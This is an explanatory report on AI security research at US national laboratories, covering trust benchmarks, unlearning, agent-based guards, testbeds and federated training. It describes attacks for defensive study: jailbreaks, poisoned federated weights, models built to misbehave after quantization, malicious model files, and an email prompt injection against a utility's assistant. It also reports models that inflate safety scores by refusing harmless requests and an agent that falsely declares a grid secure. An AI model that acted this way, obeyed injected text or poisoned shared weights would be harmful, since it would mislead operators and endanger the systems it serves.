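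The close match between the two ceilings is probably partly luck. Three researchers who know the subject are not a representative sample. The attack was also designed to fool the model, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, their figure does not measure how people would perform against an attack aimed at people. They posted some of the pictures in an online quiz so that others could improve the estimate. The invalid pictures are more persuasive evidence, since anyone can see from them that a perfect score would require a model to give the wrong answer.

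The result applies to one type of network and one small set of images. It suggests that scale alone won't solve the problem of adversarial examples, and that better training methods and fairer tests are needed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which cites the Livermore study, still treats the problem as open.

### Measuring trust in language models

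Two Livermore papers from 2024 address broader questions about language models. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the methods and some of the difficulties remain relevant.

For *TrustLLM*, Kailkhura joined a large international team led by Lehigh University. The team reviewed more than 600 papers and proposed eight dimensions of trustworthiness, according to LLNL:

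| Dimension | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | State facts, admit limits and avoid making things up |
| Safety | Resist manipulation and requests for dangerous help |
| Fairness | Avoid stereotypes and discriminatory answers |
| Robustness | Cope with unusual or unexpected inputs |
| Privacy | Keep personal information to itself |
| Machine ethics | Recognize right and wrong, and human emotions |
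| Transparency | Explain how it reached an answer |
| Accountability | Show where its answer came from |

The team tested 16 models, including ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on 30 public datasets. One privacy test used half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Transparency and accountability were harder to measure than the other dimensions of trustworthiness.

None of the models was trustworthy by the team's standards. Most refused to reveal private information when told to follow a privacy policy, but the best model at recognizing stereotypes was right only 65 percent of the time. The models answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than open-ended ones, so multiple-choice tests alone can overstate how well a model performs. Companies' closed models generally did better than open models. Kailkhura thought this might reflect the money companies had invested in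 them.

The team also found that some models earned good safety scores partly by refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on dangerous requests but be useless. A safety test therefore needs harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and should report both how often a model answers dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Kailkhura warned against judging a model on any single dimension, because a model with good ethics scores might still be easy to attack.

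*Decoding Compressed Trust*, which Kailkhura, Diffenderfer and Bartoldson wrote with university colleagues, examined how shrinking a model affects such scores. The team applied five methods of quantization (less precise weights) and pruning (fewer weights) to leading models of the time.

Each additional bit doubles the number of values a weight can take. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, a 4-bit weight has 16, and a 3-bit weight has 8. A model with 13 billion weights needs about 26 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits but only 6.5 at 4 bits, which makes it practical on much cheaper hardware.

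Quantization generally preserved trustworthiness better than pruning, and on some tasks 4-bit models did better than 8-bit ones. But a compressed model could improve on ethics and fairness while getting worse on privacy. Beyond a certain point, further compression reduced trustworthiness. Diffenderfer said the team wanted to find that point, but it evidently varies by method and task. An organization that compresses a model should test the version it will use, because the original's scores may no longer apply.

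At Oak Ridge, Austria and colleagues found that shrinking small models generally made them less robust. This does not really conflict with Livermore's result, because the Oak Ridge experiment measured accuracy under two attacks, while Livermore's covered many other kinds of behavior in much larger models. Diffenderfer and colleagues at Livermore had also found an earlier exception, showing in *A Winning Hand* (2021) that compression could make image classifiers more robust to data unlike their training data.

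*TrustLLM* and the compression study are Livermore's clearest public examples of treating unintended model behavior as a problem even when nobody tried to cause it. The tests check for failures such as invented facts and stereotyped answers, but not for whether a model is pursuing an aim of its own.

### Making a model forget

More recently, researchers have looked for ways to change a model's behavior. One approach is unlearning, where the aim is to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without damaging the rest. For example, a laboratory might want a model that can help with ordinary biology but not with biological weapons. The surest method is to train a new model from scratch without the dangerous documents, but this is far too expensive for large models.

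Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested the cheaper alternatives. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura were among the authors, with researchers from Michigan State University and IBM. These methods adjust the weights of an existing model to minimize

loss on the forget set + λ × loss on the retain set

The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains unrelated text that it should still handle well. A higher λ protects the model's general ability more. In representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), the forget loss is small when text from the forget set produces meaningless activity inside the network. The retain loss is small when text from the retain set produces the same activity as it did before unlearning.

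The researchers measured unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. They defined effectiveness as 100 percent minus the model's accuracy. Each question has four options, so a model that has completely unlearned the material would get 25 percent right by guessing and score 75 percent for effectiveness. A higher score would suggest that the model still has some of the knowledge, because it has to recognize the right answer to avoid it consistently.

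Pal and colleagues tested how much of the forget set these methods need. They applied RMU to Zephyr-7B-β, a small open model, using random samples of 1, 5 and 10 percent of the biology documents, and averaged five trials. With enough training, 5 percent of the documents worked almost as well as all of them. Even 1 percent was enough, but it took more than 70 passes through the sample instead of one. The model's general knowledge scores stayed about the same.

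Seventy passes through 1 percent of the documents involve about as much reading as 0.7 passes through the whole set, so the small sample reduces the number of documents needed but doesn't save much computing. This could still be valuable where the documents are dangerous or classified, since fewer people would need to handle them.

The result may also mean that the test is too easy. The researchers traced much of the effect to a small number of keywords in the documents, so a model may learn to fail when certain words appear without losing the knowledge behind them. Choosing documents with more sophisticated methods made little difference compared with choosing them at random. The effect also appeared with another unlearning method and with a benchmark based on news articles and *Harry Potter* books. Models that unlearned from a small sample resisted jailbreaks about as well as the others,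 but they may be easier to retrain on the unlearned material. This matters for an open model because anyone who downloads it can retrain it.

### Guarding a model from outside

*AegisLLM*, by Cai, Shabihi and other researchers from the University of Maryland and Livermore, describes a way to protect a language model with four cooperating agents, without changing the model's weights. An orchestrator reads each request and decides whether it is safe. It sends safe requests to a responder, which writes an answer for an evaluator to check. It sends unsafe requests, such as those for help with hacking software, to a deflector, which gives an uninformative reply or, if the request is a multiple-choice question, picks an option at random.

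The operator can improve the agents' instructions automatically as new attacks appear, without retraining the model. But each question now requires several calls to a language model, which adds time and cost.

*AegisLLM* also shows that the WMDP score is a poor measure of the knowledge a model contains. If the orchestrator caught every dangerous question, the deflector's random answers would be right 25 percent of the time, and the system would get a perfect unlearning score of 75 percent even though the model had lost none of its knowledge. This may not matter for a model that stays on a laboratory's own computers, because users can reach it only through the agents. But a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the agents.

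Other papers by the group change the model itself. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025), which Kailkhura co-wrote with internal research funding from Livermore, defends against jailbreaks by patching the layers that encourage affirmative words such as "Sure", with which a jailbroken model tends to start its answer. Bartoldson and Kailkhura also helped write *STAR-1*, which uses only about 1,000 training examples to make reasoning models safer. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Later work such as *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) cites *STAR-1*. *STAR-1* uses "alignment" in the common industry sense of training a model to follow safety rules, which mostly concerns how it handles harmful requests and is narrower than the problem of misalignment.

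### A testbed for the power grid

In April 2026, Livermore launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed with the Energy Department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). The testbed is meant to help utilities decide whether to install a particular model. The laboratory's papers offer little direct help with that decision.

According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, national laboratories and other qualified organizations can use the testbed. They upload a model that supports energy operations, planning or grid management, then run adversarial tests on it. The results show how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, whether it might expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in. FedScoop's *DOE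 launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* also describes users running the tests themselves.

With an uploaded model's weights, the testbed could calculate gradients and run white-box attacks, which a chat window would not allow. The department has not listed the attacks it uses. The upload requirement may exclude some users. A utility that rents a model over the internet usually has no copy to upload and would need the vendor's help. Vendors may be more willing to help a laboratory that sells no rival product.

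The department emphasizes that users can compare models and see which is more robust "and by what margin". Suppose that a grid operator is choosing between two models that forecast demand for electricity. In normal conditions, model A is wrong by 2 percent on average and model B by 3 percent. When an attacker tampers with the sensor readings, A's error rises to 15 percent and B's to 6 percent. If attacks affect a share p of the forecasts, the average errors are

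A: 2(1 − p) + 15p = 2 + 13p

B: 3(1 − p) + 6p = 3 + 3p

The two models have the same average error when p is 0.1. Model A has the lower average error if attackers tamper with fewer than one forecast in ten, which seems very likely. But a grid can absorb many small errors and still fail because of one large one, so the operator might sensibly choose B. The testbed can measure performance under attack, but it cannot estimate how often attacks will happen or how much damage a bad forecast would do, because these depend on the operator's own network.

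A good result also applies only to the attacks tested and, unlike a certificate, does not rule out a stronger one. The model is also only one part of a control room. Even a robust model may not protect an operator if the software around it accepts commands from anyone, and an operator may be safe with a fairly weak model if attackers can't reach the sensors and staff check its forecasts against another source.

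In July 2026 CESER and LLNL followed Mjölnir with Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents that work with power systems and industrial controls. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that conventional benchmarks may not predict how an agent will behave in a control room, because they change only the model, while an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings.

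Stormbreaker's users can change any of these parts and measure the effect, which the department calls "configuration transfer". For instance, an operator could give the same agent a different tool for calculating power flow and see whether its advice got worse. Even three models, four sets of instructions, three sets of tools and five environments make 180 configurations. Starting from one configuration and changing one part at a time would cover only 12 of them, and could miss a failure that occurs only when two parts change together.

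The other method, "limit discovery", makes a task harder until the agent fails. An operator might ask an agent to keep the grid stable after one power line goes out, then two, then three. On a conventional benchmark with one failed line, two agents that pass would look equal even if one could manage five failures and the other only one. How an agent fails also matters. If it wrongly declares the grid secure instead of admitting it has no solution, the operator may not look for one.

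This kind of failure can happen without an attacker, so Stormbreaker can test for unintended behavior as well as attacks. The department also wants operators to use it to learn how much AI could help someone attack the grid. Organizations that want a demonstration or want to collaborate can use an AI-FORTS email address the department provides. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, CESER also funds Sandia projects under the AI-FORTS name to protect energy infrastructure from AI-enabled threats.

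The department does not appear to have published results from either testbed or said how many organizations have used them. Utilities might object to publishing a list of weaknesses in software they run, but even an anonymous summary, such as the range of scores for demand forecasting models, would help an operator judge whether its own model scored unusually badly.

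## What do Sandia and Pacific Northwest do?

Sandia's researchers approach AI much as they approach computer simulations of nuclear weapons. They ask how much evidence a decision requires and whether they have it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) studies AI security as one part of a large program in science, energy and national security. Neither laboratory appears to have a dedicated unit like Oak Ridge's CAISER.

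### Lessons from weapons simulations

After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories came to depend on simulations to judge whether a weapon would still work. They needed a consistent way to decide when to believe a simulation. In 2007, Sandia published the Predictive Capability Maturity Model. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) describes the model as a procedure for collecting evidence. The evidence falls under six headings: geometry, physics, correctness of the code, numerical accuracy, agreement with experiments, and uncertainty.

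Each heading has levels from 0 to 3. At level 0 for uncertainty, analysts rely on judgment alone, which may be enough for exploratory work. At level 3, they have analyzed all the uncertainties, made no significant assumptions and had independent experts review the work. The required level is higher when a wrong decision could do more harm and when the decision depends more on the simulation.

In simulation, verification means checking that the computer solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the results match the real world. Suppose the error in a method for calculating heat flow should fall to a quarter when the grid spacing is halved. An engineer can verify the code by running it at both spacings on a problem with a known answer. If the error falls only by half, the code probably has a bug.

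A neural network has no such test, because it is not built from equations that predict how fast its error should fall. In theory, a large enough network can approximate almost any function, but Acquesta points out that in practice training can get stuck on a poor solution.

Sandia's researchers therefore began with scientific models that combine known equations and machine learning:

rate of change = known equations + neural network's correction

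In Acquesta's example, a model of an epidemic, the equations describe how infection spreads and the network learns what they leave out. The correction can bring the model closer to the data, but it also adds uncertainty about the network's weights, design and training. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025), a paper with a Sandia lead author, warns that good practice has lagged behind the development of such models.

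Acquesta also distinguishes credibility, trustworthiness and trust, which people often use interchangeably. Credibility is the technical evidence for a model. A model is trustworthy if its biases are known and people can interpret it. Trust is the state of mind of the person who relies on the model, and people can trust a model that has no credibility. In 2024 Sandia's five-year goal was to move toward a certification process for trusted AI.

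### Testing a model that flags defective parts

One of Sandia's test cases is a model that predicts the health of aging devices from electronic waveforms, which engineers collect without damaging them. Oldfield (2022), in *AI for Security*, lists detecting aging and counterfeit parts among the uses of AI in nuclear deterrence, and notes that there is very little data.

A simpler version would label each part "good" or "defective". Sandia News lists six questions for judging the credibility of scientific machine learning, adapted from questions used for simulations. The table applies them to this hypothetical model.

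| Element | Question about the parts model | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do the training parts represent those it will inspect? | Records of ages, batches and suppliers |
| Domain knowledge | Does it respect the physics of aging? | Scores that change as known aging effects grow |
| Code | Does the software work correctly? | Repeated tests after every update |
| Explainability | Can engineers understand why it flagged a part? | The section of the waveform that mattered most |
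| Validation | Is it right about parts it did not train on? | Dissection of a sample of parts |
| Uncertainty | Which doubts could more data remove? | Agreement among several trained models |

Validation shows why scarce data is such a problem. Suppose the engineers test the model on 10 defective parts and it flags all 10. If its true detection rate is r, it has a probability of rⁿ of catching all of n defective parts. The lowest rate that the engineers cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence is

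r = 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 parts this is 0.74, so the model might still miss about a quarter of all defects. The engineers would need to test 59 defective parts, with no misses, to show that the model catches at least 95 percent of defects, and 299 to show at least 99 percent. A factory that rarely makes defective parts may not have that many. The engineers could damage some parts deliberately, but artificial defects may not resemble real ones, which raises the first question in the table again.

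Sandia's project also aimed to divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the measurement itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. One common way to separate them is to train several models and compare p, the probability of a defect that each assigns to the same part:

total uncertainty = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

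If every model gives a probability of 0.5, the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero. The waveform is ambiguous, and a better sensor might help more than extra training data. If half the models give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.16. The average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but now the models' predictions differ, so more examples of similar parts could resolve the uncertainty. In both cases an engineer should inspect the part by hand.

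Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* describes a project to develop such methods for cases where experiments are expensive or few. In *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, by Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, Sandia's credibility team has also begun to rate explanation methods. This is a sensible precaution because a convincing explanation can raise people's trust in a model even if the explanation is wrong.

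None of the six questions is specifically about an attacker. Someone selling counterfeits might change a part's waveform to avoid detection, a problem that does not arise with worn parts. Acquesta lists "potential adversarial issues" among Sandia's needs, so the laboratory is aware of the problem, but an engineer who used only these six questions could overlook it.

### The Trust Maturity Model

Another Sandia team developed a rating system that explicitly covers security. *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems* (Steinmetz, 2024) presented a version with seven criteria: performance, robustness, bias, transparency, security, safety and usability. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) combined these into five dimensions. The team's goal is for people's trust in a system to match how trustworthy it is.

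| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Known for a similar task | Measured on the actual task, with some estimate of uncertainty | Measured in every relevant way, including how well people work with the system |
| Bias and robustness | Not measured | Main biases identified, and each measured in at least one way | Several kinds measured and explained to users | All known kinds measured, with the resulting error |
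| Transparency | Users cannot tell how it reaches an answer | Users have a rough idea | Users have an approximate but faithful idea | Users have an accurate idea |
| Safety and security | No safeguards | Safeguards that users cannot check | Safeguards from trusted parties, red teaming, private inputs and known training data | Protection against sophisticated misuse and all known threats |
| Usability | No interface, or one for developers only | Basic interface and instructions | Interface tested with users | Interface that adapts to the user |

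An expert scores each dimension separately for a particular task. A system earns a level only if it meets every criterion for that level. Steinmetz and colleagues regard level 4 as an aspiration for most systems and think a lower level is often the right target.

The performance score reflects how well people know what a system can do, not how well the system performs. The parts model that caught 10 out of 10 defects could earn level 3 because its engineers measured it on the real task and estimated their uncertainty. But its true detection rate might be as low as 74 percent, which could be unacceptable for a weapon.

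Steinmetz and colleagues scored two real systems. The first was ChatGPT, running GPT-4, as an aid to an analyst answering questions on nuclear science. The second was a set of PhaseNet models, which pick out the arrival of earthquake waves in recordings from Italy.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
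| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT did well on general science tests, but Steinmetz and colleagues knew of only one public set of nuclear science questions, with 100 items, so they could not assume it would do as well in that field. Users also could not see its weights, and their questions went to OpenAI, which matters if the questions are sensitive. PhaseNet's performance was better understood. It found about 80 percent of the waves, give or take 5 points. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but newer models' results on general tests may also not carry over to a specialist's task.

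PhaseNet's low score for safety and security shows a weakness of the method. Its training data is public, which meets one requirement for level 3, but it remains at level 1 because it has no safeguards. A seismologist who runs it offline on public recordings may not need safeguards, while the same score would be alarming for a chatbot that handles classified reports. Steinmetz and colleagues recommend using the ratings flexibly and admit that some criteria are subjective. They do not report whether two experts would give the same system the same scores, or whether the scores improve users' decisions. Without such a test, their rating system is best treated as a checklist for discussion.

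### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Philip Kegelmeyer of Sandia had spent decades building machine learning models, often breaking them by accident, before he began to study his mistakes formally in 2013. He reports that sponsors funded his work on "counter-adversarial data analytics" continuously for the next decade. The work covers statistics, signal processing and other kinds of analysis as well as AI. Eugenio (2024), also at Sandia, reused Kegelmeyer's scheme for classifying attacks, described earlier, almost unchanged in a talk on adversarial machine learning.

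Kegelmeyer argues that researchers should describe a specific adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy before they study an attack. He considers most early research on evasion unrealistic by this standard, because it assumed a white-box attacker who could change any pixel but had to keep the change invisible.

He contrasts this with an attack on medical scans meant to get a particular patient misdiagnosed with lung cancer. The attacker needed to know what scans with and without cancer look like, and had to plant malware in the hospital's network. The malware then used a generative model to add a convincing tumor to the patient's scan. This attack requires more than mathematics, but a real criminal could attempt each step.

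Some attacks on AI need no machine learning. Kegelmeyer cites the artist Simon Weckert, who in 2020 created false traffic jams on Google Maps by pulling a cart full of smartphones along empty streets.

Two of his Sandia colleagues, Smith and Ingram, develop this point in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). They argue that an intruder who already has access to a computer will often find it easier to tamper with the AI system directly than to calculate an adversarial input. The intruder might also aim to slow a model down or flood its operators with false alarms until they stop paying attention, rather than steal files as an ordinary hacker would.

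Smith and Ingram divide the targets into models, data, software, the environment in which a model runs, and hardware. In early 2024, for example, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited Pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Malicious models that used the same weakness were still appearing a year later. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a harmful package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular AI framework. Developers' installation software installed the harmful version by default, and the package stole user names and files.

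An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves after a developer compresses it by quantization. This is another reason to test the compressed version as well as the original.

Smith and Ingram recommend checking digital signatures, opening unfamiliar models only in isolation and limiting automation in AI agents. A signature shows that nobody has altered a file since its publisher signed it, but the publisher may have poisoned the model before signing it. Their survey collects other people's findings and reports no new experiments, so it does not measure how often each kind of attack succeeds.

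In an earlier Sandia paper, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues proposed a broader test with three parts. Evaluators would attack the model, examine the software around it, and check whether it still works in an environment different from the one it was developed in. The third part tests for ordinary unreliability, so this approach comes closer than most to covering both attacks and accidents.

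Sandia's two lines of research conflict over explanations. The credibility questions and the Trust Maturity Model both favor systems that explain their outputs, but Kegelmeyer warns that explanations help attackers. He imagines a system that classifies vehicles as enemy tanks, enemy trucks, friendly tanks, friendly trucks or school buses. If it reports a score for each class, an attacker can use the scores to reconstruct secret training images. If it reports only "enemy tank", its operator cannot tell whether the scores were 0.7 for a tank and zero for a school bus or 0.4 and 0.2, which most commanders would want to know before firing.

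One solution is to show the operator the scores and everyone else only the label. This fails if an enemy captures the operator's equipment, so designers must decide which danger is greater. Kegelmeyer advises buyers to demand the training data and full access to any model they buy, though he says few tools exist for inspecting models. He also suggests spending the first 1 percent of a project's budget on describing the adversary.

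### One model from three laboratories' data

Commercial language models contain little information about nuclear weapons engineering, because the documents are not on the internet. Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos each hold such documents but cannot easily share them. In December 2025, Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* announced a prototype called Chandler, which was trained on data from all three laboratories without the data leaving the laboratory that held it. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the larger purpose is to shorten the modernization of nuclear weapons, which can take more than a decade.

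The technique is federated learning. All three laboratories start with the same model. Each trains its copy on its own documents for a while, then sends the new weights to be combined. The laboratories receive the combined model and start the next round. In the standard method, the combined value of each weight is

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the three laboratories' values and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the sizes of their datasets. Suppose that one weight is 0.20, 0.26 and 0.50 after training, and that the datasets are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The combined weight is 0.248. A simple average would be 0.32, which gives the smallest dataset much more influence. This choice matters for Chandler because the laboratories' datasets are unequal, but Sandia has not said how it weights them.

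According to *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), the team started with Meta's open Llama models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and later added a 30-billion-weight Nvidia model. It tried combining the copies through swarm learning and federated averaging. In swarm learning, the laboratories communicate directly and one of them, chosen at random, does the averaging. In federated averaging, a central server always does it. The team used federated averaging for larger models because each copy of the 70-billion-weight model takes up about 130 gigabytes, and the computer that averages the copies needs enough memory for several.

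The team first tested the system on about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from public research papers dated January 2024 or later. The Llama models' training data ends before then, so the papers' contents should have been new to the models. The researchers divided the papers into three parts and compared the training times.

| Size of model | All papers at one site | Sandia's third only | Federated, three sites |
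|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion weights | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion weights | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished |

At a single site, the 70-billion-weight model trained faster than the 8-billion-weight one because it used 64 processors instead of four. Federated training was faster than training at one site because three sites worked at once. Splitting the work perfectly among the sites would have cut the time to about a third, or 15 hours for the 8-billion-weight model. Federated training took 13 hours longer than that because of coordination and probably waiting, since the federated times can include time in the queue for a supercomputer.

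Carlson gives no scores for the quality of the federated model, although the team chose the public papers partly to compare it with a model trained in one place. The prototype shows that the laboratories can train a model together, but outsiders cannot tell how much they gain from doing so. Reliability was also a problem, because the server and the three sites spend most of their time waiting for training to finish but must stay synchronized throughout. A failure at one site can stop the whole run.

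Federated learning reduces some security risks because no laboratory has to send its documents elsewhere. An intruder who breaks into one site does not find the other two laboratories' files there, and a laboratory can withdraw without having to retrieve copies of its data.

But the weights carry information. A model can memorize passages from its training data, and someone with access to the finished model might be able to extract them. An engineer at Livermore could in principle learn something from a Sandia document they aren't authorized to read. Sandia Lab News says research will continue into how to keep the model from memorizing or repeating the data.

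Kegelmeyer recommends differential privacy, as do Smith and Ingram. This method adds carefully measured noise during training. It guarantees that including any one document changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Here ε is a privacy limit the developer chooses. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an observer can learn very little about whether a document was in the training data. But the protection weakens when a secret appears in many documents. For 20 documents, the maximum factor is e^(0.1 × 20), or about 7.4. Weapons laboratories probably repeat important facts in many reports, so they would need a much smaller ε, and the extra noise would make the model less accurate. Sandia has not said whether Chandler uses differential privacy.

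Poisoning also remains a risk. Suppose that, in the simple average above, two laboratories submit weights of 0.20 and 0.26, and an attacker controls the third. The attacker can set the combined weight to 2 by submitting 5.54. The server could reject such extreme values, but a more patient attacker would make small changes over many rounds. An unusual value may also be legitimate, because the project aims to learn things that only one laboratory knows. Encryption that hides each laboratory's weights from the server would protect privacy but make poisoned weights harder to spot.

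These risks are smaller among three government laboratories with vetted staff than they would be among strangers on the internet. They will matter more if the method spreads. Carlson says the team is adapting it to train models of physical systems for Genesis, the Energy Department's program for AI in science.

### Assurance at Pacific Northwest

PNNL's researchers often call their AI security work "assurance." PNNL describes research into failures caused by "design and development flaws" as well as by adversaries. Its *Trusted and Responsible AI* page lists a 2021 paper on how well models that answer questions about a text cope with noise and deliberate attacks. At a homeland security meeting in 2023, PNNL researchers presented work on image models that must withstand both natural and adversarial corruption.

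*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025), a study led by PNNL data scientist Luke Richards, is the clearest recent example. It examines systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules. The network interprets an image or a sound, and the system applies the rules to the network's output to reach a conclusion.

Suppose a system has to decide whether two handwritten digits, each either 0 or 1, are the same. The network estimates the probability of each digit, and the rules calculate

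P(same) = p₁(0)·p₂(0) + p₁(1)·p₂(1)

If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first digit being 0 and 0.8 to the second being 0, the result is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. Developers can calculate gradients through this formula, so they can train the network using only the final answers, without labeling the individual digits.

This convenience means the system could get a perfect score without reading a single digit correctly. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 would give the digits probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and the formula would then give 0.02 + 0.72, the same answer as before. An engineer could discover the error by looking at the network's readings, whereas an ordinary neural network has no such intermediate step to inspect.

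Richards and colleagues compared systems built with Scallop, a programming tool for this approach, with ordinary neural networks on images and audio. They measured resistance to attack, calibration (whether answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time), whether the systems worked equally well for different users, and how easily people could interpret them. The combined systems were not better in every case. They did better where the task had defined arithmetic operations and the inputs were large and complex, conditions in which ordinary networks had difficulty learning reliable reasoning.

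They also found that some systems had learned shortcuts that made them more vulnerable to attack, even though they ordinarily performed just as well. Interpretability helped reveal the shortcuts, which is useful to testers because comparing accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The result applies most directly to tasks whose rules someone can write down, such as adding quantities or checking a part against a specification. It applies less directly to chatbots, because few people could write rules for everything a chatbot has to do.

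### Defining terms and advising utilities

Richards was also first author of PNNL's comments on an earlier edition of NIST's terminology for attacks. According to PNNL's *Guiding Artificial Intelligence Terminology Standards* (2023), he and eight colleagues urged NIST to broaden its terms from adversarial machine learning to the whole field of secure AI. Richards noted that researchers and their sponsors rely on NIST for definitions, so its wording can affect what people decide to test.

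NIST does not seem to have accepted the main suggestion. The edition that Vassilev and colleagues published in 2025 is still called *Adversarial Machine Learning* and still excludes flaws that arise without an adversary. There is a good case for keeping the document narrow, because a list of attacks is easier to keep precise than a guide to every kind of failure. PNNL's researchers also had a point, because an agency that tests only for the listed attacks could approve a model that fails without being attacked.

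Richards and Marisa DeCillis, a cybersecurity adviser at PNNL, then contributed to *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an October 2024 report from Georgetown University's CSET. Both had spoken at the June workshop on which CSET based the report. According to PNNL (2024), DeCillis was struck by the difficulties small organizations face. A large electricity company can hire AI specialists, while a small rural one may have to retrain its existing computer staff. This seriously limits testbeds such as Livermore's Mjölnir, because a utility needs someone who can upload a model and understand the results.

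Richards helped write the technical part on the risks of using AI across office computers and the systems that control physical equipment. He warned that this could leak information from one to the other. For example, a utility might connect an AI assistant to both its email and its control room so the assistant can answer questions about outages. Someone could then send an email that tricks the assistant into revealing how the grid is operating.

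### The Center for AI @PNNL

PNNL has a center for AI, but security is only one part of its work. In December 2023, less than three months after Oak Ridge announced CAISER, PNNL (2023) announced the Center for AI @PNNL to coordinate hundreds of researchers. Keeping AI "secure and trustworthy" was one of its priorities, but more of the announcement was about hurricanes, microbes, batteries and the power grid. In an article for PNNL (2024), the center's director, Court Corley, called it a "virtual research hub" and listed assurance alongside scientific discovery and training staff to use AI.

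Corley told FedScoop that nearly all AI systems have "inherent biases and inherent security flaws", and that national laboratories have a role in building, securing and evaluating large models. PNNL's public studies of attacks on AI cover a much smaller range of systems than he described.

Some of PNNL's best-known recent work uses AI to protect computer networks. ALOHA, which PNNL (2026) announced in January, is an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude to reconstruct cyberattacks. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) explains that an analyst describes a real or imagined attack in plain language. ALOHA then recreates it with Caldera, an open-source simulation tool, and defenders test and update their protections. In March, PNNL's *AI Effort Moves from Novelty to Front Lines* (2026) reported that the laboratory had started using its AI research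 to defend its own computers.

These projects may well make networks safer, but they do not test whether the AI itself can resist attack. That question is especially important for a tool such as ALOHA, because anyone who gained control of it would have an agent that turns written descriptions into working attacks.

### Finding the research from outside

Sandia's AI security research is spread over several programs. *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative* (Feddema, 2021) describes an initiative to coordinate some of it. In fiscal 2021, 126 of the projects supported by Sandia's internal research fund, or 28 percent, had a significant AI component, up from 80 the year before. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, and Sandia does not appear to have published a separate count for security. Sandia's BANYAN Institute coordinates work on generative AI.

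CAISER lists its mission, director and research topics on one page. To find comparable work at Sandia or PNNL, an outsider has to know which terms the researchers use.

| Search term | What it leads to |
|---|---|
| Counter-adversarial data analytics | Sandia's research on attacks since 2013 |
| Credibility | Sandia's evidence for scientific models |
| Trusted AI, trust calibration | Sandia's initiative and its rating system |
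| AI assurance, assured AI | PNNL's research on attacks and accidents |
| Trusted and responsible AI | PNNL's older papers on robustness |

Searching with the right words may still not turn up the research. Sandia's publication page for *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems* has only the note "Abstract not provided", and the Energy Department's catalog record has no abstract either, so a reader has to find the poster separately. At PNNL, the center's list of AI publications for 2025 opens with dozens of journal articles on subjects such as power cuts after cyclones, flow batteries and mussel larvae. AI security research often appears at conferences or as preprints, so a list of journal articles is a poor place to look for it.

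This probably leads outsiders to underestimate both laboratories relative to Oak Ridge. Kegelmeyer's program at Sandia was about ten years old when CAISER opened, but it had no center to announce. Being spread out helps the researchers, because those who study a model's weaknesses may work beside the engineers who plan to use it. But agencies and companies that want a model tested must first work out which group to call.

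## What part do the laboratories play in testing commercial frontier models, and should it grow?

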